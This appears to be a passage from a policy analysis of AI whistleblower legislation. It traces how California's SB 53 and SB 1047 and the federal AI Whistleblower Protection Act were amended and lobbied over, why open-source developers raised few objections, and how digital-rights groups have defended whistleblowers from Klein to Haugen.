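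The other reason is timing. Wiener had said early in the year that he was waiting for the report of the governor's working group and might add its recommendations. Trade groups that expected a larger bill in the summer had little reason to spend effort on a small one in the spring. They may have been silent in April because they approved of the bill or because they were waiting for the larger one.

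### July: what trade groups said about the whistleblower clause

Wiener expanded the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its report, adding duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. A week later he accepted amendments from the privacy committee that included yearly audits from 2030.

The whistleblower clause now covered contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with catastrophic risk, and it barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that assessed such risks for them. The committee's amendments also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, which made it easier for a worker to qualify for protection.

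The number of supporters more than doubled. The July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), listed new supporters including Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group; SEIU California, a service workers' union; the University of California; and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. A few small technology companies were also new supporters, such as Elicit, which makes an AI research tool. A coalition letter of 7 August, published by Encode (2025), supported the July text and its "important whistleblower protections".

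Six organisations registered opposition to the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it. All six represent businesses, and none is an open-source developers' organisation or a digital-rights group.

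CalChamber and its allies objected directly to the whistleblower clause, writing that it "needs additional protection against abuse". They feared that abuse could damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. They were concerned about how many people could use the clause, arguing that anyone who worked on trust and safety or on testing a model might qualify, which could be a large group at companies of this size.

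They seem to have misread the bill, to their own disadvantage. They described the protection as limited to corporate officers and people involved with serious risks, but in the July text that limit applied only to contractors and advisers. Employees qualified whatever their job, so the protected group was larger than the one they complained about.

They also objected to calling contractors "employees", since this could confuse contractors' legal status in later disputes. They suggested that the bill instead define a "covered person" to include both groups, which would have kept contractors protected.

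The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that it left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators", and that this could harm responsible developers.

The bill's opponents gave priority to other provisions. At the hearing on 16 July, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), CalChamber and TechNet had two minutes each. Both addressed the size thresholds, the definitions and the detail that companies would have to publish, and CalChamber also addressed the audits. Neither mentioned whistleblowers. Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress told the committee, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill." The rest included the whistleblower clause, though he did not single it out.

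CalChamber's written objections discussed open-source models in connection with incident reports. The coalition argued that a company cannot report what happens to a model once other people have modified it and are running it themselves. The trade coalition made this argument on behalf of open-source development but did not apply it to whistleblowers.

### September: the clause shrinks

Wiener's bill changed again between 2 and 5 September, and most of the changes favoured the companies. The amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties was now $500 million, up from $100 million in July.

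The whistleblower clause no longer covered contractors, advisers, board members or the outside organisations that test models. Among a company's own staff, only covered employees could now report a danger that broke no law. They also needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Previously, reasonable cause to believe that the activities posed a catastrophic risk had been enough.

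One change instead broadened the clause. In July it had applied only to developers with revenues above $100 million, but in September it applied to every frontier developer. The bill now covered more companies but far fewer of their workers.

The privacy committee had to hear the bill a second time because the amendments were so extensive. Its September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the ways the bill "has since been narrowed" and explains that the changes were meant to address the opposition's concerns. The list includes the removal of contractors but omits the restriction to covered employees, which took the new right away from most of a company's own staff on all but the broadest reading. That restriction appears only later in the analysis, in the detailed description of the bill.

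The fullest account of who asked for these cuts comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic harm and bad publicity that could follow if the law shielded insiders who revealed proprietary information. Gandhi had some sympathy for this, because he thought that if too many people had access to the protections, more of them would use the law unfairly against their employers. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously.

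His colleague Adam Billen told the privacy committee on 11 September that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders", according to the CalMatters (2025) transcript. Wiener gave a similar account at the same hearing. He had good reason to listen to the administration because the governor had vetoed his previous bill.

Neither account identifies who proposed the wording. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his spokesperson declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released an archive of letters but withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff, as state law permits. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet before the vote and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

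The written objections only partly explain the amendments. CalChamber's coalition wanted the protections to cover fewer people, but it had suggested a way to keep contractors in the bill, and the amendments removed them entirely. Someone may have privately asked for more than the trade groups did in writing, or Wiener's office may have chosen the simplest cut in a hurried week. The published documents do not show why.

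### The trade groups were still not satisfied

The narrowing did not win over the trade groups. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for his changes but kept their position. They had earlier asked for safeguards, but their new letter, which the Assembly committee reproduced, questioned whether the clause should exist, arguing that SB 53 "unnecessarily re-writes California Whistleblower law for just one industry".

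Opponents argued that existing law was already strong, and that it was clear because it tied protection to illegal acts. They said companies need a clear rule, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective to provide one because researchers experimenting with new technology may honestly disagree about what counts as a risk.

The objection has some merit, because an employer can check whether an act is illegal more easily than it can predict whether a court will find a danger substantial. But the phrase they objected to had been added to the bill as a further restriction on whistleblowers, and removing it would have restored the clause's broader July wording. The phrase was also tied to a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which is about as clear as a threshold in a law on future risks can be.

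Their claim that existing law was sufficient is harder to defend. They cited section 6310 of California's Labor Code, which they described as covering unsafe working conditions. They also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety, but that act deals with corporate fraud. Neither law would help an engineer who warns that a model could assist in a chemical attack on the public.

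By September nine organisations had registered their opposition to the bill, including three new ones: the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. The Public Press counted 165 opponents on the industry side of the previous year's SB 1047, which also contained whistleblower protections. In July, Bauer-Kahan had told Wiener that the line of people waiting to object was shorter than the year before.

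Anthropic was the only frontier developer to take a public position before the committee. It supported the bill, and its letter listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the requirements it welcomed. Anthropic was not on the July list, and its letter describes provisions added in September, so its endorsement applies to the narrowed version of the bill.

The other large companies stayed quiet. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener at the September hearing why the large platforms were not taking a position, he said he could not speak for them. They may have been content with the bill or willing to let trade groups object for them. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has worked on AI bills in California, told Congress in 2024 that technology lobbyists sometimes hide behind industry groups, but he was speaking generally, not about SB 53.

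### Supporters who regretted the final text

The bill's supporters disagreed about the narrowing. Encode defended it as a balance, while Oakland Privacy, a listed supporter since April, criticized it. Its advocacy director, Tracy Rosenberg, told the Public Press that her group had wanted the protections to be "fairly broad and fairly standard", but the legislature had narrowed them to certain people in certain parts of a company, and to catastrophic threats. She said the bill would be "nowhere near good enough" if it were the only AI safety law California ever passed.

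Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network said her organisation was concerned about the narrower scope and saw it as a threat to transparency and accountability. In her view, the broadest definition of a whistleblower always gives the most protection to both the people who report and the people the technology affects.

Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network objected that SB 53's whistleblower clause protected too few people, while CalChamber's coalition objected to protecting anyone not already covered by existing law. A count of organisations for and against the bill would miss this difference, because the September list still shows the first two groups as supporters. The Assembly committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, since the amendments had gone into print only the week before.

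Some of the letters were also out of date. In a coalition letter of 24 September, published by Encode (2025), supporters still described a bill that made companies report incidents to the Attorney General, although the amendments had moved those reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The organisations that signed wanted SB 53 to become law, but their signatures are weak evidence that they approved of the narrower whistleblower clause.

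The official lists of supporters and opponents differ. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives positions that staff had verified on 9 September and includes neither Anthropic nor the Chamber of Progress. Two days later, the Assembly committee listed Anthropic as a supporter and the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, and representatives of both spoke at the hearing.

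The final votes were no longer unanimous. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the amended text 29–8 the next day. Only three senators had not voted in May, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had supported the earlier bill. The new transparency rules are a more likely reason for their change of mind than the whistleblower clause, which protected fewer people in September than it had in May.

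### The federal bill's sponsors and endorsers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had bipartisan support from the start. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) names three Republican senators, Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The House sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California.

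Six organisations endorsed the bill at its introduction. Three work mainly on whistleblowing and fraud: the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition. The others were the AI policy groups Encode, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Supporters gave different reasons for wanting the bill. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition spoke of protecting investors as well as ensuring safety. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called transparency in AI a matter of national security. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy wanted the government to have accurate information about dangers to public health and safety. Protecting people who report information can serve all of these aims, so supporters do not have to agree on which danger is the most serious.

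Later in 2025, 22 groups supported the bill in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Five of the six original endorsers signed. So did three groups known for their work on digital rights and technology policy: the Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge and Demand Progress. Organisations with quite different concerns also signed, including the National Employment Law Project, the National Consumers League and the National Decency Coalition.

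In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower advocates strongly endorsed the bill but rejected any deal that would preempt state AI laws in exchange for passing it.

These sources name no opponents of the federal bill, but its sponsors' press releases would be unlikely to mention any. The objections that trade groups raised in California would apply more strongly to the federal bill, because it covers more workers, more employers and smaller dangers.

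Neither federal list of signatories includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the American Civil Liberties Union, the two best-known defenders of civil liberties online. Both lists also omit Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. None of the four appears on the California lists as a supporter or an opponent.

Not signing a letter does not make an organisation a supporter or an opponent of the protections. It may not have been asked, may have other priorities or may prefer to publish its own views. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the federal bill when it was introduced but did not sign the later letter, which had 22 signatories. The Center for Democracy and Technology signed that letter but registered no position on SB 53.

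## Why did open-source developers and their allies raise few objections?

In 2024, open-source developers and their allies, including Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned hard against the AI bill SB 1047. They hardly mentioned its whistleblower clause.

### What they fought in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities, be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors and answer for serious harm. Most of these requirements are harder to meet for a developer that publishes its model's weights.

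A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Mark Lemley, a law professor, explained in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source companies cannot track how others change their code or ensure that an "off switch" works. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (2024), Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers who build on open models would write less code if they feared that someone might delete the model their code depends on.

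The strength of this objection depended on how one read the bill. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus replied to Li that the latest version did not require a kill switch for open models that had left the original developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued instead that this exception covered only modified versions and that a developer would still have to be able to shut down the original model everywhere. By September, amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). If that limit applied to shutdown, an open-weight developer would only have had to shut down its own copies.

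Liability was a more durable complaint. Li wrote that SB 1047 would hold the original developer responsible when someone else misused a model. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer and change the model overnight, but an open-weight developer has no such control over copies that others run. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) compared the duty to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note with it. (EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models.) The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, made a similar point about downloaded models in an open letter described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*.

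The critics expected companies to respond by keeping their model weights private. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, this worried startups because many of them build on open models and cannot afford to train their own from scratch.

SB 1047 also made developers consider future modified versions of their models. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on new data, and can remove its safeguards in the process. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed that April, a model counted as hazardous even if the danger would appear only after outside experts had modified it. Mozilla and its co-signatories doubted that a developer acting in good faith could identify tests that would give assurance about every derivative. Andreessen Horowitz worried about startups, because it read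 the bill as covering any that changed a large open model in any way. Wiener responded to such concerns by pointing to a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning.

Audits troubled open-source developers because of the cost. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill required an outside auditor although the industry had no standard measures of AI safety, and that startups and open-source projects could not afford the lawyers that big companies employ. Startups that kept their weights private had the same problem, but publishing the weights makes it somewhat worse, because an auditor can examine the version a developer released but not the versions other people make from it. If the audit finds a fault, the developer cannot fix those versions.

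### The clause they left alone

In April, SB 1047's whistleblower clause protected only employees who told the Attorney General that their company was breaking the bill's rules. Lawmakers expanded it in June, shortly after the Right to Warn letter. According to Broad-Cavanagh's *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, the version that Newsom vetoed also protected reports that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Workers could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and they needed only a reasonable belief in what they reported. The clause also covered contractors and subcontractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and required an anonymous internal reporting channel.

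Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, supported SB 1047 partly for this clause. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he said that Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval in 2022. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

The joint letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face discusses vague standards, burdens on developers, shifting thresholds and the bill's definition of open source, but does not mention whistleblowers. Neither does Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), addressed to the governor, nor Li's article. Engine (2024), a policy group for startups, did not mention the whistleblower clause when it asked legislators to reject the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter to Wiener does not mention whistleblowers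 either, though it has seven headings, makes several constitutional arguments and even objects that the bill did not define "outputs" or "influence".

Meta's position is less certain. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a five-page letter from June 2024 in which the company complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Markup reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower protections in their lengthy letters. Google declined to comment on the protections, and Meta declined to make its head of California policy available.

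The large companies may have held back more out of caution than because they were content with the protections. Vox had reported on OpenAI's exit agreements only that May, and a company that attacked whistleblower protections in the following months would have invited questions about its own contracts. That worry seems less likely to explain the silence of Mozilla or EleutherAI.

### Statements on SB 53 and the federal bill

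When Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The statement concerned the whole law and came after the September amendments, so it shows that Meta could accept the narrowed clause but not that it wanted one.

Li moved further than Meta. She had lobbied against SB 1047 and then became one of the three researchers who led the governor's working group, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The group's report, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, notes that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. It suggests that policymakers consider protecting whistleblowers who report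 a broader range of activities. This is the nearest thing to an endorsement from a prominent defender of open models, but the report is a joint one on many subjects and doesn't show how much this recommendation mattered to Li.

Andreessen Horowitz kept to the constitutional argument it had used against SB 1047. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* mentions a post by the firm suggesting that some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade between them. The doctrine has little force against a rule on how California employers treat their staff, and none against a federal statute.

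The Assembly privacy committee's July and September 2025 analyses of SB 53 list no position from EleutherAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla or Hugging Face, though any of them may have commented elsewhere.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, did criticise the whistleblower clause in detail. His congressional biography, *About Neil* (2025), lists him as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which wants emerging technologies to develop freely. He shares many of open-source developers' worries about regulation, though he is not one himself. In *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written after the amendments of 5 September, he said the clause "hasn't gotten much scrutiny" and called it a potential "layoff shield".

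Chilson imagined a covered employee who expects to lose her job and files a whistleblower claim. Because an injunction would stay in force during an appeal, the company might be unable to dismiss her for months, even if her claim was weak. It would therefore feel pressure to settle. He proposed requiring evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, making employees post a bond or pay costs in meritless cases, and allowing a quicker appeal.

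Chilson's second complaint was about the anonymous channel. He expected plaintiffs' lawyers in all kinds of corporate lawsuits to use the quarterly reports to directors as proof of what the board knew, and companies to respond by concentrating on paperwork that protected them. He wanted the summaries to be confidential and to go to an audit or ethics committee.

Chilson is right that the standard for an injunction is low, but he exaggerates when he writes that an employee could freeze her dismissal with "hardly any evidence". The court needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and if she alleges retaliation, that requires some connection between her report and the dismissal. He wanted to keep the protections, with these changes.

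None of this has much to do with open weights. Chilson did raise an open-weight problem with SB 53, but in a separate section of the post, on transparency reports. He feared that a developer might have to update its report whenever an unaffiliated and possibly anonymous person substantially modified its model.

### Testing the explanations

Several explanations fit the silence, and the three bills differ enough to test them a little.

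| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in spring 2025 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties beyond whistleblower protection | Safety tests, shutdown, audits, liability | None for AI companies | None |
| Size threshold | $100 million in training costs | $100 million in computing power | None |
| Public computing | CalCompute | CalCompute | None |

The simplest explanation is that a whistleblower clause regulates employment rather than the release of models. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw publishes it, forbids developers from silencing or punishing certain employees. A developer can comply without knowing who has downloaded its model or what they have done to it, so the main objections to SB 1047 do not apply. This would explain the silence about all three bills. It also fits the complaints about SB 53's clause, which came mainly from trade groups that represent employers.

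Size thresholds explain less than they appear to about the lack of objections to SB 1047's whistleblower clause, because in 2024 open-source developers did not trust the thresholds to exempt them. Mozilla and its co-signatories predicted that startups, researchers and universities would soon be training models above the limit. Andreessen Horowitz counted at least three models that already exceeded the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuning, up from none 16 months earlier. Groups that expected the rest of SB 1047 to cover them should have expected the same of the whistleblower clause, yet they did not object to it. Thresholds may better explain why they did not object to SB 53, which does not cover most open developers.

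There is little sign that anyone held back objections to SB 53 because it offered public computing through CalCompute. SB 1047 contained the same offer, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face applauded it but still asked for significant changes to the bill's fundamental structure. Engine liked CalCompute enough to recommend pursuing it in different legislation. Chilson skipped it in his discussion of SB 53 because he did not think it mattered. CalCompute might have made an organisation with no strong view of the whistleblower clause more willing to leave the early SB 53 alone, but an organisation that disliked the clause could have attacked it while praising CalCompute.

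Limited attention explains more, at least in 2024. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* that many things were wrong with SB 1047 but he would focus on one, its "hazardous capability" designation. A campaigner opposing a bill will naturally use the argument that alarms the most people, and a developer facing a penalty of up to 30 per cent of a model's development cost has little reason to write about anonymous reporting channels.

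But attention cannot be the whole explanation. In April 2025 SB 53 was, in MultiState's description, "largely a whistleblower protection bill", with few other provisions to distract critics, yet no organisation registered opposition that month. Some open-source groups may, like the trade groups, have been waiting for a larger bill. Others may have taken no interest in a bill that imposed no duties on them, which is close to the employment explanation.

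The last explanation is that insiders' disclosures would mainly embarrass closed companies. The best-known whistleblowers of 2024 came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face argued that outsiders can more easily test open models and assess their risks. By the same reasoning, the public depends more on employees to learn about a closed model. Mozilla also complained to Newsom that a few large technology companies were coming to control AI, and stronger rights for those companies' staff would not conflict with that concern.

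This explanation is plausible but only partly true, and none of the open-source groups gave it as a reason. An open-weight company still has secrets before release, including its test results and its reasons for publishing, and outsiders can examine the weights only after release, when it is too late to withdraw them. Employees of Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights, signed a September 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, along with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Broad-Cavanagh counts more than 100 current and former employees among the signatories.

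The federal bill ought to be the best test of these explanations, because it has no size threshold, no computing offer and no more burdensome provisions to attract objections instead. It would protect employees of a small open-source company as well as those of OpenAI. If thresholds or CalCompute had kept open-source developers from objecting, they should have opposed the federal bill. Mozilla and Hugging Face do not appear to have campaigned against it, which slightly supports the employment explanation. This evidence is weak because the bill has received little attention. Small developers may not have heard of it, and organisations with small policy staffs usually wait until a bill looks likely to pass before responding.

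### Could an insider's report stop a release of weights?

Open-source developers have one good reason to worry about whistleblower protection, though their 2024 letters did not raise it. Suppose a company above SB 53's computing threshold plans to publish the weights of a new model. Just before the release, a member of its safety team tells the Attorney General that anyone could strip out the safeguards and get expert help with a biological weapon. Even if she believes that nobody should publish the weights of such a model, the company may not punish her for the report if she has reasonable cause to think the danger is catastrophic.

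Suppose an expert employee warns the state in writing that a model is dangerous before its planned release. A closed company could still launch on schedule with a stricter filter and adjust it later. An open-weight company could not recall the copies if the employee turned out to be right, and it would have published the model despite the warning. Its lawyers would probably advise it to wait. If the employee had also used the internal channel, the resulting records for the board, which worried Chilson, would make the company more cautious still. A few employees who opposed open release on principle could therefore delay one model after another without having to prove that any of them was dangerous.

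The main reply is that neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lets anyone block a release because an employee has reported a danger. SB 53 provides for fines when a large developer breaks its transparency rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, comparing the bill with SB 1047, pointed out that SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut down a model. The federal bill deals with retaliation, and its remedies are reinstatement and money. An official who received an employee's report would need some other law to act on it.

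A court can issue an injunction under section 1107.1. Chilson wanted the law to state that emergency orders could include "no operational directives", but legislators did not add those words. Still, the injunction exists to protect an employee from retaliation, and a judge who postponed a model's release to reverse a demotion would be going far beyond that purpose. SB 53 also reduces the risk of publicity by exempting whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law and keeping the annual summaries of them anonymous.

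The employee could have written to the Attorney General before SB 53 existed. The law limits what the company may do to her afterwards, which will make such reports more common, and some of them will be wrong. Even a mistaken report could delay an open-weight developer's release by a few weeks. That delay matters, but a release can't be undone, so a correct warning is far more useful before it than after.

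The worry had a firmer basis in SB 1047. The April 2024 version allowed the Attorney General to ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights if there was an imminent threat to public safety, and an insider's report would have been an obvious piece of evidence. Andreessen Horowitz objected to the deletion power in its letter that August, but did not connect it with the whistleblower clause.

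## Why do digital-rights groups defend whistleblowers, and where do they stand on AI?

Digital-rights groups have reason to want whistleblower protection because several of their best-known lawsuits and campaigns began with an insider's disclosure. They have also defended people who leaked documents to the press, a kind of disclosure that neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect. But most of these cases concerned government surveillance, and only some of the groups have taken a position on AI whistleblowers.

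### Mark Klein and the secret room at AT&T

Mark Klein was an AT&T technician for 22 years. He had just retired when the New York Times reported in late 2005 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was spying inside the United States, and he realised that he had seen how the agency did it. In early 2006 he brought more than a hundred pages of AT&T diagrams and tables to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). According to EFF's tribute to him, he had connected cables carrying internet traffic to devices that copied all of it to Room 641A, a secret NSA room in AT&T's San Francisco office.

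EFF sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T* on 31 January 2006. That June the court refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the government's argument that it involved state secrets. In July 2008 Congress passed an act that let the Attorney General have such lawsuits dismissed by certifying secretly to the court that the surveillance had not happened, was legal or had the president's authorisation. A judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear EFF's appeal in 2012, according to EFF's history of the case.

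Klein also took his evidence to journalists, congressional staff and at least two senators. EFF used it in a second lawsuit, this one against the NSA. AT&T threatened to sue Klein but never did. EFF credits him with helping bring about reforms but admits that neither Congress nor the courts ended the mass surveillance he exposed.

### Chelsea Manning and the Espionage Act

Chelsea Manning, a US Army private, gave classified documents to WikiLeaks, which published them. A court-martial convicted her of offences including six violations of the Espionage Act of 1917 and sentenced her to decades in prison.

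The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Chelsea Manning's appeal. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Civil Liberties Union in Support of Appellant* (2016), it argued that the Espionage Act was too vague to use against people who leak to the press. Officials at every level leak, it said, so prosecutors could choose to punish only the leakers they disliked. It compared Manning with David Petraeus, a former CIA director who had disclosed what the ACLU considered far more sensitive secrets for selfish reasons, but who pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and avoided jail.

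They also objected that the military judge had refused to weigh the public value of the disclosures against the government's interest in secrecy. The ACLU accepted that the government may keep narrow categories of national security information secret, but argued that the First Amendment requires a court to consider the public interest before punishing a disclosure.

EFF filed a separate brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. According to the summary in NACDL's *United States v. Manning* (2016), the groups argued that breaking an organisation's rules on computer use is not hacking, and that corporate policies don't give people enough notice of what would be a crime.

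The Army's appeals court upheld the conviction in 2018. The judges held that Manning had no First Amendment right to disclose the documents and had broken the nondisclosure agreements she signed, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Chelsea Manning Loses Wikileaks First Amendment Appeal*. She was already free because President Obama had shortened her sentence the year before.

### Edward Snowden and the phone records lawsuit

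In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed through journalists that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. One of the leaked documents was a secret court order that required part of the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The ACLU, which was one of those customers, sued immediately.

The government argued that the ACLU had no standing because it had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle it to sue. The leaked order made this argument much harder to sustain. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously that the Patriot Act did not permit the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following month.

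Snowden faced charges under the Espionage Act. The ACLU's Ben Wizner became his principal legal adviser in July 2013, and in 2016 the organisation campaigned for a pardon with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The ACLU's *High-Profile Campaign Calls on Obama to Pardon Edward Snowden* objects that the act treats giving secrets to journalists the same as selling them to a foreign government, and that Snowden could not argue in court that the public had benefited. Obama left office without pardoning him.

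### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager, complained to the SEC and leaked internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. On 5 October 2021 she told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook had repeatedly misled the public about its research on children's safety and how well its AI systems worked, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021).

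Digital-rights groups welcomed Frances Haugen's evidence but did not always share her conclusions. Haugen wanted Facebook reformed rather than broken up, while EFF used her testimony to argue that the government should consider breaking it up. In *New Facebook whistleblower shines light on algorithmic harms* (2021), Fight for the Future thanked all the whistleblowers involved and called for a privacy law strong enough to end Facebook's business model. Haugen thought adjusting outdated privacy rules would not be enough. In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen*, she asked first for independent researchers to have full access to the company's data.

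Common Dreams (2021) reported that more than 40 organisations had joined a campaign for a privacy law and a congressional investigation. Four years later, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive privacy law. In October 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect and reward workers who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), which announced the bill, cites Haugen as the inspiration but mentions no protection for leaks to a newspaper.

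EFF and Fight for the Future did not need to agree with Haugen about regulation to value what she disclosed. A group could likewise defend an AI researcher's right to report a danger even if it thinks she exaggerates it.

### Does the reasoning carry over to AI companies?

Digital-rights groups defended whistleblowers mainly because they value free expression, think the public should know how powerful institutions act in secret, and oppose retaliation against those who speak up. These reasons do not all apply equally to AI companies.

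The free speech argument loses most of its legal force at private AI companies because the First Amendment restrains the government. A private company does not violate it by firing an employee for what she said. The amendment does give government employees some protection. Since *Pickering v. Board of Education* in 1968, courts have weighed a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the government's interest as an employer. An engineer at OpenAI has no such protection unless a legislature creates it, so a group that values her freedom to speak has good reason to support a statute protecting it.

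A statute can also protect people whom the First Amendment does not. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. A government inspector punished for a warning in her own inspection report might therefore have no First Amendment claim. SB 53, by contrast, gives its strongest protection to employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.

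The argument about secret power partly applies to AI companies. The ACLU's strongest claim in Manning's case was that disclosures of government illegality or misconduct should almost always outweigh the interest in secrecy. That claim does not cover a private company's dangerous but lawful model. But Haugen's complaint that only Facebook could "look under the hood" applies well to an AI company that alone knows the results of its safety tests.

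Company and government secrecy can also overlap. Klein's employer, a private company, was helping the NSA. AI companies now supply the government too, and EFF's Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee that merging the two kinds of secrecy could hide AI surveillance from plaintiffs and independent auditors (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). An AI employee who discovered that the government was using her company's model to spy on Americans illegally would be in much the same position as Klein.

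The case against retaliation carries over best, because workers can be fired or sued whether their employer is public or private. AT&T threatened to sue Klein, and OpenAI's exit agreements put departing workers' equity at risk. The brief on hacking law is also relevant, because if breaking a company's computer policy were a federal crime, an employee who copied test results to show a regulator could be prosecuted as well as fired. The Supreme Court reduced that risk when it narrowed the hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

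### Where the groups stand on AI whistleblower laws

The Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge and Demand Progress signed the 2025 letter supporting the federal bill. According to the letter, as quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, insiders rather than regulators have been among the first to warn about new technologies, often when the conduct was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The Center for Democracy and Technology has been fairly consistent, since it also supported part of Manning's appeal. Demand Progress earlier publicised the case for pardoning Snowden.

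EFF has been active on AI policy but does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53's whistleblower clause or the federal bill. Guariglia's June 2026 testimony covered surveillance, cybersecurity and government secrecy but did not mention whistleblowers. He did complain that excessive classification and "overbroad protections for vendors' commercial information" obstruct congressional oversight, which is close to an argument for protecting people who report to Congress.

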